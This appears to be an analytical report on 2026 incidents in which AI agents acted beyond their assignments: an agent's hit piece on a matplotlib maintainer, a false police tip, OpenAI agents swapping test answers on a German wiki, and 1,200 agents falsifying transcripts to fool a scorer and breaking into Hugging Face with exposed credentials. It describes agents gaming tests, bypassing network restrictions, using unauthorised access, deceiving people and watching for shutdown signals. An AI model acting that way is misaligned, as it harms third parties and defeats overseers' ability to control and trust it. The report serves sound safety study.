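Nobody has taken agents that had a cause on Moltbook, removed their personas and watched what they did in another setting. The closest evidence is Alexander's look at the imitation sites that agents and their owners built in the first week. On a copy of 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, agents used the local style of writing correctly but weren't especially offensive. That suggests models can keep their trained manners in a setting that invites bad behavior. It doesn't show whether agents would keep an aim they picked up on Moltbook after leaving it.

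There is even less evidence that a whole group had a goal. Agents could vote on posts, but the votes only ranked the posts and didn't produce decisions for members to carry out. An agent founded a "Claw Republic" with a manifesto, but a government also needs a way to make decisions and act on them. The strike never had more than three declared supporters.

The agents' owners have better evidence than any of these studies could use. An owner could compare an agent's SOUL.md and memory files from before and after its visits to Moltbook, look for aims that nobody had asked for, and check whether its ordinary work had suffered. Doing this for a few hundred agents, with similar agents that had never visited Moltbook as a control, would reveal more about their goals than studying another million posts.

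## Have agents pursued their own aims on sites that people use?

Individual agents have done things on public sites that nobody asked them to do, such as attacking a programmer's reputation and sending a false tip to the police. In the best-known cases, an assigned task, a persona or a human helper explains most of what happened. In the case that is hardest to classify, the agent's owner published its personality file, SOUL.md, which happened in only a few cases.

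### The agent that attacked a programmer

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make the library run faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. He had also written up the task as practice for beginners.

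The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had looked up his past work and personal information, and that the post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and guarding a "little fiefdom". Some details in the post were false. According to Willison (2026), the agent then linked to the post from the discussion of its rejected code. In a second post it listed what it had learned, including "Fight back". It later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. The maintainers eventually decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected it whoever had written it.

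The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and said the only guidance they gave the agent afterwards was "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator apologizing to Shambaugh if the experiment had harmed him. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

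The SOUL.md file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, call things out, support free speech and push back if humans or other AIs tried to bully it. The file's "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since getting a model to behave badly usually takes much more elaborate instructions.

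Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The agent was publicly active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in, which Shambaugh took as good evidence of autonomy. The agent also produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have, so software very likely did the research and writing. This is weaker evidence about whose idea the attack was, because the operator could have sent a one-line order at any time, and nobody else has seen the operator's messages to the agent.

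### Its own aim, or a persona?

If the operator's account is true, nobody told the agent to target anyone. When Shambaugh blocked it, the agent tried to get its way by publicly pressuring him instead of writing code. The operator may not have written all of the agent's persona, and couldn't say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file or changed. The operator had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that its time there had changed the file. OpenClaw's default version of the file, SOUL.md, invites the agent to rewrite it. If the agent added "Don't stand down" after reading other agents' posts, an agent community would have caused harm elsewhere.

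The other reading requires far fewer assumptions. The operator wanted code accepted, told the agent to blog and respond without asking, and either gave it a character that never backs down or let it develop one. Such a character would probably answer a rejection with an angry post, and the internet has many such posts for a model to imitate. Shaming Shambaugh into accepting the code would then be an instrumental subgoal of the agent's assigned work. The hostility didn't last, since the agent apologised and is not known to have attacked anyone else.

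The agent's attack on a volunteer's character surely broke its persona file's rule about not being an asshole, but the file contained conflicting instructions, and the model followed the more combative ones. The persona and the task together still explain the attack better than an independent aim does. The link to Moltbook is a guess by an anonymous person who has a reason to play down their own part. At least one line in the file, "Your a scientific programming God!", looks as if a human typed it. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely supplied several lines and the agent edited the file further.

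Dated copies of SOUL.md would show when each line appeared, and the agent's logs might show who added it. An experiment could test how much the disputed lines mattered by giving many copies of the agent the same rejection, half with those lines and half without. If only the copies with the lines wrote attacks, the operator could have prevented this attack by removing them. If both halves wrote attacks, the cause would lie elsewhere in the file or in the model. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so the experiment would have to include all those models.

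Shambaugh accepts that such agents may just be playing characters but considers this irrelevant, because a burglar's victim suffers the same harm whether the burglar is a career criminal or only trying out the lifestyle. That is right about the harm, but the distinction matters a good deal for preventing the next attack, because a persona is far easier to change than a disposition trained into the model.

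### Truth Terminal and its creator

The human's role is clearer in the case of Truth Terminal, an X account that became famous in 2024. Its creator, the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey, had earlier left two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talking to each other, and they came up with a joke religion based on an obscene picture from the early internet. Ayrey wrote about the religion with Claude's help. He then trained a version of Meta's Llama model on material that included this writing and his own conversations with AI, and gave the trained model an account.

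Truth Terminal promoted the religion, claimed to be suffering and asked for money to secure its independence. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October a stranger created a cryptocurrency token named after the religion. Truth Terminal endorsed it, and within weeks the token had a market value of hundreds of millions of dollars.

Ayrey was in effect both developer and operator. He chose the training material, ran the software and approved posts before they went out. Even if he hadn't planned for the model to keep writing about the religion, he saw that it did and kept publishing the results, so it is hard to call the religion an unassigned goal. His approval also makes the posts weaker evidence of how the model behaved. If the model wrote ten posts and Ayrey published the two funniest, readers would see a much more single-minded character than he did.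 The requests for money are no better as evidence, because the model couldn't spend the bitcoin without Ayrey's help.

The idea for the religion came from a conversation between two copies of one model. It then entered the training data of another model, Truth Terminal, which promoted it to the public. This is an early example of posts and conversations shaping later training, although a person passed the idea along at every step.

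### Personas that users carry from chat to chat

Other AI characters have spread with the help of many people who had no common plan. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had developed delusions. Many belonged to people posting on behalf of an AI character that claimed to be sentient and wrote mystically about spirals and recursion. Most of these characters had appeared in ChatGPT when it ran GPT-4o.

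The AI characters that Lopez called Spiral Personas persuaded their users to promote certain interests, including the "awakening" of more such personas. Users could do this by publishing a "seed", a text that anyone could paste into a new chat to bring out a similar character. They could also use a seed to revive a persona that had disappeared. Lopez considered psychosis the exception and many of the cases fairly benign, but judged that most were parasitic.

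A text can appear to spread on purpose even when nothing intends it to spread. Suppose 1,000 people each receive a different poem from a chatbot, and ten of the poems happen to end with a request to post them online. The ten recipients do so. Each posted poem leads two more people to paste it into their own chats, where the model writes a similar poem with the same request, and they post that too. After five rounds, 630 such poems are online (10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 + 320), while the other 990 original poems remain in private chats. Nobody designed the poems to spread, and the model needn't have any aim that outlasts a single conversation. As with a chain letter, the text contains the request, and people carry it out for their own reasons, such as keeping an AI companion alive.

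This example also points to a weakness in Lopez's evidence. Only 1% of the original poems included a request for readers to copy them, but someone searching Reddit would find 630 poems with that request and might conclude that chatbots are determined to reproduce. Lopez's survey can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is among people who talk to chatbots. Public posts also leave out most of the private conversation before them, so it is often unclear whether the model or the user first brought up awakening.

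The word "parasitic" is also open to dispute. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that many users may have thought they were giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings in danger. On that view, they were misguided altruists, and the model hadn't exploited them. The two descriptions are compatible, since a text that appeals to people's kindness may spread very well. But calling the relationship parasitic requires knowing that it left the user worse off, which is hard to judge from the user's posts.

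Similarity between personas also doesn't prove that one produced another. Anthropic found that pairs of Claude Opus 4 copies drifted into spiritual talk without anyone passing them a text, so a model's own tendencies can produce the same themes repeatedly. To separate the two causes, a researcher could start many new chats, include a seed text in half of them, and count how often the persona appears in each half.

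Later writers have refined the idea more than they have tested it on users. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes the same search of Reddit accounts, so it isn't independent confirmation. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critical reply, credits Lopez with giving later investigators something definite to argue about. *Persona Parasitology* asks what biology would predict if these personas behaved like parasites. It treats the pattern of text as what reproduces and the persona as more like a symptom. This correction is useful because a gentle and apparently sincere persona could still come with a text that spreads aggressively, so asking the persona about its intentions would reveal little about how widely the text will spread.

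In the best experimental follow-up, by Papadopoulos and colleagues, self-spreading messages tended towards themes close to those Lopez had described. But those messages came from a deliberate search, so it is still unclear whether Spiral Personas arose mainly through copying or mainly from GPT-4o's own tendencies.

### A false tip to the police

An agent doesn't need a persona or a cause to do something its operator doesn't want. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases, Claude tried to get data that it lacked permission to see or hadn't paid for. In others, it ran commands on someone else's server or submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

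The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the page's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They said in a statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

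The agent that sent police false evidence about a murder was pursuing its assigned goal, without properly considering the people who would receive the form. Anthropic had asked for plausible things to do on a web page, and the obvious thing to do on this one was to submit a tip. On a bakery's site, the same agent might have ordered a cake. Its action sounds like an attempt to obstruct justice or get attention only when the task is left out. To suggest an unassigned goal, the agent would have to do something its task didn't call for, such as returning to the police site during unrelated work.

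Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in the report to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. An agent that does this passes the test of finding new means, but it can still be pursuing the goal its operator assigned. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh may also be a case of persistence, though Rathbun had a more colourful persona and the obstacle was a person.

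Outsiders can't fully check this explanation, because it comes from Anthropic, which both trained and ran the model, and the company withheld details to protect the organisations involved. But Anthropic's response fits the explanation. It said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. If Claude had instead picked up its aim from other agents, Anthropic would also have needed to trace the messages that carried the aim and check the memory files of every agent that had read them.

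## What did agents do on the public wikis they turned into message boards?

In May and June 2026, agents run by OpenAI used a nearly abandoned German wiki to swap answers to a timed test. When the site's administrator deleted their pages, some agents put up backups. OpenAI hadn't asked the agents to swap answers or put up backups, but both helped them with the task it had given them.

### A timed task and a dormant wiki

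In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) reconstructed what happened from the edit history of DseWiki. The 25-year-old wiki for German-speaking software developers had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI set its agents a web-lookup task and meant them to read the internet without writing to it. An agent usually faced five questions in a row. In one example, the agents believed they had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question. They then had 43 and a half minutes of downtime, when they could search and experiment but didn't know the next question. They had very little time for later questions, such as 65 seconds. An agent that had already seen another agent's answer could do far better in that time than one that had to start searching. The researchers don't know whether the task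 was part of training or testing.

Agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, and first succeeded in editing another, DseWiki, on 24 May. At first they mostly posted lists of useful links, which a human moderator cleaned up on 2 June, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. On 16 June activity rose sharply, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, and agents began to address one another directly. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July.

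Press reports give different totals for these events, mainly because they count different things. Von Arx and colleagues found about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 on DseWiki alone. Stanciuc's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026) reports "more than 15,000" edits, which is compatible with that figure and may come from a more cautious count. Every total is probably a little low, because the wikis didn't reliably keep very short edits. The posts on DseWiki span about six weeks, but the period is closer to two months if it starts with the attempt on 11 May.

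The agents signed their posts with 3,700 different names they chose themselves, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. The number of agents could be higher or lower, since one agent could use several names and several agents could pick the same one. About half the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", referred to OpenAI, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

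### What the messages were for

Most of what the researchers describe had one of four purposes.

| Purpose | What agents did | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for answers | Posted requests for help with a question | The agent that asked |
| Pooling results | Recorded questions, timings and answers on shared pages | Any agent with the same questions |
| Helping later arrivals | Left links, techniques and instructions | Agents that had not yet started or were behind |
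| Keeping pages up | Warned of deletions and made backups | Any agent still using the pages |

Pooling worked because different agents faced the same questions. Page titles mention cashiers and construction wages, which suggests that many questions were about American statistics. Thomas Larsen, one of the four researchers, wrote that the agents sent "lookahead parties", apparently to find out what was coming. Some agents also tried to predict future questions.

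Agents helped later arrivals with more than answers. On 20 June an agent posted a way around one of OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent claimed it had worked. Agents also set up signals to discover when OpenAI would shut them down.

The conflict between the agents and the site's administrator escalated on 19 June, when an agent noticed that the administrator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order. It made a backup with a title starting with "ZZZ" so that the page would last longer, and a notice told readers where to go if the original disappeared. Some agents also posed as the site's moderators.

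### Was cooperation more than a means?

The agents were assigned the goal of passing the test, but noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* points out that the task didn't instruct them to collaborate. Preserving the board was even further from what OpenAI wanted, since the company had tried to stop its agents from writing to the web at all.

An agent that asks for an answer is clearly trying to do better on its own test, but it is less obvious why an agent would post one. Suppose two agents get the same five questions, and one starts ten minutes before the other. The first posts each answer as it finds it, and the second copies them. This helps the second agent a lot but doesn't help the first, because the second hasn't reached the questions the first still has to answer. If all agents cared only about their own scores, the early ones would have no reason to post, and the board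 would be of little use.

There are several possible explanations. An agent may not have known whether it was ahead or behind, and may have posted in the hope of getting something back. It may have treated the test as a joint effort by every agent taking it. Developers train models to be helpful, so it may have helped because another agent asked. It may also have continued the pattern of the page in its context, or training may have rewarded the habit.

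If agents saw the test as a joint effort, they also wanted other agents to pass, which nobody had assigned them to do. This would be a modest extension of the assigned goal, and it took little effort to pursue, since an agent with 43 minutes of downtime could post without giving up any of its own answers. The backups show that agents found new means when someone blocked them, but a backup page is just as useful to an agent that only wants to pass the test itself.

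The last posts, in July, were about a different topic, according to Willison. We would expect this if agents used the board for whatever task they had at the time. Agents attached to the wiki itself might have returned to maintain the old pages. But OpenAI may have shut down the June agents before they could, so their absence is weak evidence that they weren't attached to it.

The habit could also have lasted without any agent remembering it. An agent with nothing about the wiki in its context could read the warning about deletions, follow it to the backup and take over preserving the pages. The wiki then worked much like a shared persistent memory, which OpenAI could not clear by ending an agent's session.

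There is little sign that the agents thought of themselves as a single group. They called the group a "swarm" in only three posts, or about one in 6,000, though they might have expressed the same idea with "we" or "team", so the count isn't conclusive. They could have filled a board with answers without making joint decisions, and much of what they posted may be simple copying, as the models of De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia suggest.

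Some readers found the case much more alarming. One commenter on LessWrong's page for *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* pointed to the attempts to predict questions and to learn when shutdown would come, and thought that agents this aware of their situation could break out of training to pursue ultimate goals of their own. That is a reasonable worry about abilities, but finding out when a shutdown will come is different from trying to prevent it, and an agent taking a timed test has an ordinary reason to want to know. Larsen described the agents as "hyper-focused on succeeding at their tasks" in a post quoted in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

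Mowshowitz instead concludes that a harmless assignment, looking up statistics, was enough to lead agents to deceive a site's users and try at length to get around restrictions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a cybersecurity test, so people could argue that OpenAI had more or less told them to hack, but that argument doesn't apply to these agents.

OpenAI could test whether the board mattered to the agents for its own sake. It could give every agent different questions, so that no answer would help anyone else, and see whether agents still posted and made backups. It could also provide an official board and see whether agents still looked for other boards. Mowshowitz relays a suggestion from the commentator deepfates that developers should give these systems an open place to communicate because communication is such a central drive for them. If agents used the official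 board and stopped looking elsewhere, they would be easier to monitor, but we still wouldn't know whether they wanted company or only answers.

### What the researchers could not see

Von Arx and colleagues could read what the agents wrote on the wiki but not their chains of thought, which OpenAI holds. The researchers say the chains of thought would probably provide much more evidence about motives. They might show whether an agent made a backup to get its own next answer or to help agents it would never meet.

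The attribution to OpenAI was also circumstantial at first, because anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher". The network data was stronger evidence. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents went quiet the next day. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had found the board and probably stepped in.

OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents were its own, without explaining why they stopped. The test might have ended, but it would be quite a coincidence for that to happen a day after the first visit.

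### The dispute over disclosure

OpenAI at first disputed the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the report before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. On the day the report appeared, Reuters cited people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had known about the case for weeks and kept quiet. Some of these sources also said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation, according to the Reuters passages that Willison quotes.

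The next day, 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it now called the "wiki incident". It classed the episode as misalignment, similar to cases it had already reported, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. In a statement quoted by CTech, it said its own practices "need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities". But Nolan noted that OpenAI still hadn't said what it had known or when.

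Mowshowitz called this a cover-up, pointing out that the wiki was missing from both OpenAI's 26 August technical report on the Hugging Face attack and a 31 August letter to members of Congress. In his view, one of the members' questions clearly covered it. The outside researchers who examined the July attack couldn't cover the wiki either because, as Redwood Research explained, earlier incidents from training were outside their remit.

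OpenAI did tell one authority, the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the case.

OpenAI's argument about standards has some merit, since companies can't report every odd thing a model does in testing. But it is less convincing here because the agents had spent weeks writing to someone else's site. Willison also found a cover-up hard to understand, since the evidence was on the public internet.

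Von Arx went further and doubted that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki case. That is hard to establish, because if OpenAI staff did find the board in June, the company could have searched for other boards without telling anyone. Public pressure might have made it search harder, though.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, had already told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that the law should cover such incidents.

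### More sites within days

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described how volunteers soon found traces of agents beyond the German wiki. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they had identified at least 12 more sites by 9 September. One was a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July to post links for each other. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

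Some agents also collected crime statistics from an FBI site, using access codes that other people had left exposed. The data was meant for the public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not broken into a private database. This was unauthorised, but it doesn't show agents cooperating.

In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit Wikipedia pages and misuse a public note-taking tool (Greig, 2026). Other agents, probably also OpenAI's, had written notes about their tasks in the tool, but this "did not appear to turn into coordination". So agents can write in the same public place without forming a community.

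Cormac Slade Byrd, who co-wrote the original report, told Nolan that the new finds showed agents to be "even more persistent and clever" in finding ways to collude. The finds show that DseWiki wasn't an isolated case, but the dozen sites aren't a dozen independent cases either. The researchers think that many of the traces came from the same group of agents, which would have shared a developer and probably much of their training. The finds are better evidence of how often these agents looked for places to write than of how common the behaviour is among agents in general.

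### An offer of help on GitHub

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times in total across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

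One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and materials it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The most serious case was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused.

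AISI concluded that the agents did these things to complete the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet in this way. It can't yet say when they understood that they were dealing with the real world.

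The offer on GitHub resembles the help on DseWiki, and its motive is just as unclear. The agent may have wanted help with its own run, or it may have seen the challenge as shared. Either way, later agents received working accounts as well as advice. Resetting the agents' machines would not have removed these, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left.

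## What were the 1,200 agents behind the Hugging Face attack trying to achieve?

The agents were trying to pass a test. Many had tasks that no one could complete honestly, and in July 2026 about 1,200 of them found one another and tried to fool the program that would mark their work. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn more about that program. In a perverse way, all of this served the goal OpenAI had assigned. It is harder to explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others, which OpenAI had not asked them to do.

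### One agent asks for help

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

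ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks have no solution, because the named weakness doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. The board attracted agents that were stuck, which were a small fraction of all those running.

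The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the weakness it was supposed to use could never reveal the flag. On the evening of 8 July, it realised that other agents were using the same internal system and might have similar tasks, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one of them wrote in its chain of thought.

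PHASEONE10841 didn't realise that it had set this off, and thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It was partly right, since other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, and OpenAI had unknowingly wiped a previous board on 6 July when replacing its host system. The agents' readiness to contact one another evidently didn't depend on one agent's idea.

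In the first hours, most messages were about solving tasks in the intended way. Agents with identical tasks teamed up, although OpenAI hadn't meant them to cooperate.

### The check the agents feared

Within about four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also read the record of each agent's actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. Most of their work over the next few days, including the attack, was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI wasn't using, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell.

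The agents called a member of the group "poisoned" if the flag had already appeared in its record, and they warned newcomers not to look at the flag. Their mistake was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so an agent that submitted the flag and passed couldn't tell the others.

The supposed check also gave agents with different tasks a common interest. A way to fool the scorer would help every agent with an impossible task, while a solution to one task would help only the agents working on it.

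On the morning of 9 July, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, which let it do far more work before its run ended. The investigators call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had them remove part of its name. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, reasoning that the new agent "can take over research". PHASEONE[big] was itself poisoned, so it wanted to make a flag look properly earned and to remove the evidence that it had already seen one.

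It divided the work into three projects. Agents would try to replace the program they had to attack with an easier one, falsify the records of their actions, or interfere with the scoring. By 10 July, most messages on the board were about one of these.

Agents inserted false entries into at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, although the ones investigators found were small and obvious tests. When the agents reasoned about these alterations, they nearly always considered how to deceive the scorer, and very rarely how to deceive people. They openly described what they were doing in their chains of thought and made no apparent attempt to disguise it there.

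### From the scorer to Hugging Face

The agents' main aims changed quickly, as this summary shows. All dates are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents were mainly trying to do |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Get help with their own tasks |
| 9 July | Find an answer to every task, then make it look properly earned |
| 10 July | Fool the scorer, while some agents sought access to private data on Hugging Face |
| 11 July | Break further into Hugging Face, mostly for clues about the scorer |
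| 12 July | Continue the attack with far fewer agents |
| 13 July | Regain control of OpenAI's internal software system as access to Hugging Face ended |

PHASEONE10841 seems to have started the search for a way into Hugging Face. It had noticed a restricted dataset there containing another model's attempts at a similar test, and it asked whether anyone had log-in details. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found some that people had left exposed online. Early the next morning, it got files from Hugging Face's own servers. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the attack, but this soon rose above 90%. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack.

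Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 8 to 9 a.m. on 11 July, and tag each agent's reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting access to the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
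| Obtaining shared infrastructure or log-in details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning a favour | 21 |

Agents had between three and four of these reasons on average. The model tagged the scorer as the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or records as the main reason for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags closely. The first two reasons also overlap, since an agent might want another agent's records to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated it.

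OpenAI gave a simpler account, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR and Redwood disagreed in a statement to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They said the agents could already generate the answer to any task and mainly wanted to trick the scorer. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that one of the investigators had also expected to find a theft of answer keys.

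The agents already had a way to produce every flag two days before they broke in, which favours the investigators' account. But the two accounts differ less than they seem to, because an agent that thought it had to show its working could still use a genuine solution, and 89 of the 100 were interested in solutions or records. On both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass the test.

Many of the agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. JAN183411, which became one of its main coordinators, hoped other agents' logs might contain something new, and added that it could "help broader ecosystem". PHASEONE[big] wondered whether Hugging Face's machines might be running the programs the agents had to attack. When a search found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, though its run ended soon afterwards. An agent that wanted power over Hugging Face for its own sake would have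 had less reason to stop.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, and by early that morning all eleven agents the investigators' AI had identified as the attack's leading coordinators were gone. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs but don't know why. We therefore can't tell whether the agents would have submitted their answers and finished, as the task explanation predicts, or found something else to do together. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

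### Assignments, holds and vetoes

The agents on this board could make joint decisions, which the agents on Moltbook and the German wiki had hardly done. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. During the attack, JAN183411 and another agent, LILY, assigned agents to separate "lanes".

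The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could be the "owner" of a file or project, ask others to "hold" while it worked, or veto a plan. In one case, a team had prepared a substitute for one of the test programs, and only agent B was supposed to change the shared copy. When the copy disappeared and B didn't answer, agent D considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the copy missing. D checked how long a teammate had waited in an earlier case, then announced a countdown. When no one vetoed the plan, D put up its own copy. B later came back and thanked D.

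Other decisions were nominally joint but involved little consultation. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Agents also overwrote each other's work and took one another's names by mistake. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them.

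Some agents treated the board as a source of permission. One had obtained log-in details for another company's cloud service. It noted that nobody had called a hold and that nothing on the board prohibited using the details outside Hugging Face, and apparently concluded that it could look around. OpenAI, its operator, had given no such permission. OpenAI says the causes of the incident included messages that led other models away from their goal, the impossible tasks, and the models' persistence.

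This makes the board the best candidate among the 2026 cases for a group with a goal. Its members shared a picture of the situation and an objective, and they had ways to decide who would do what. But the objective was close to what most of them already wanted. Most had arrived wanting to pass an impossible task, and the group was looking for a way for all of them to pass. It never found one that it trusted, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

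### Agents that held back

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely stopped them. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

At least one agent worked out that another agent was probably responsible for some harmful datasets on Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. Another agent found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to because of the ethical risk, but it kept using log-in details it had no right to use.

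The group also stopped one plan on ethical grounds. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It was unsure whether this was appropriate, so it asked the board for "CONSENT_or_VETO". An agent signing itself 38148C vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected was apparently the same one that had found the Hugging Face log-in details and so made the attack possible.

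So the agents still had scruples, but applied them unevenly. They treated deceiving a person by email as worse than breaking into a company's servers. We can't infer that the board generally restrained its members, because a message there also brought hundreds of agents into the attack.

None of the agents alerted a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered it. One thought that reporting exposed log-in details wasn't its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify. One instead posted a warning on the message board, where the readers were other agents.

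### Risking a run for the group

The strongest evidence that agents had an aim nobody had assigned them is that they risked their own results to help others. Some experiments required an agent to accept that it might fail. For example, an agent could set up a program to send information to the board when the scorer ran, to find out how the scorer worked. The agent's own run would be over by then, so it could gain nothing from the information, and a fault in the program might spoil its score.

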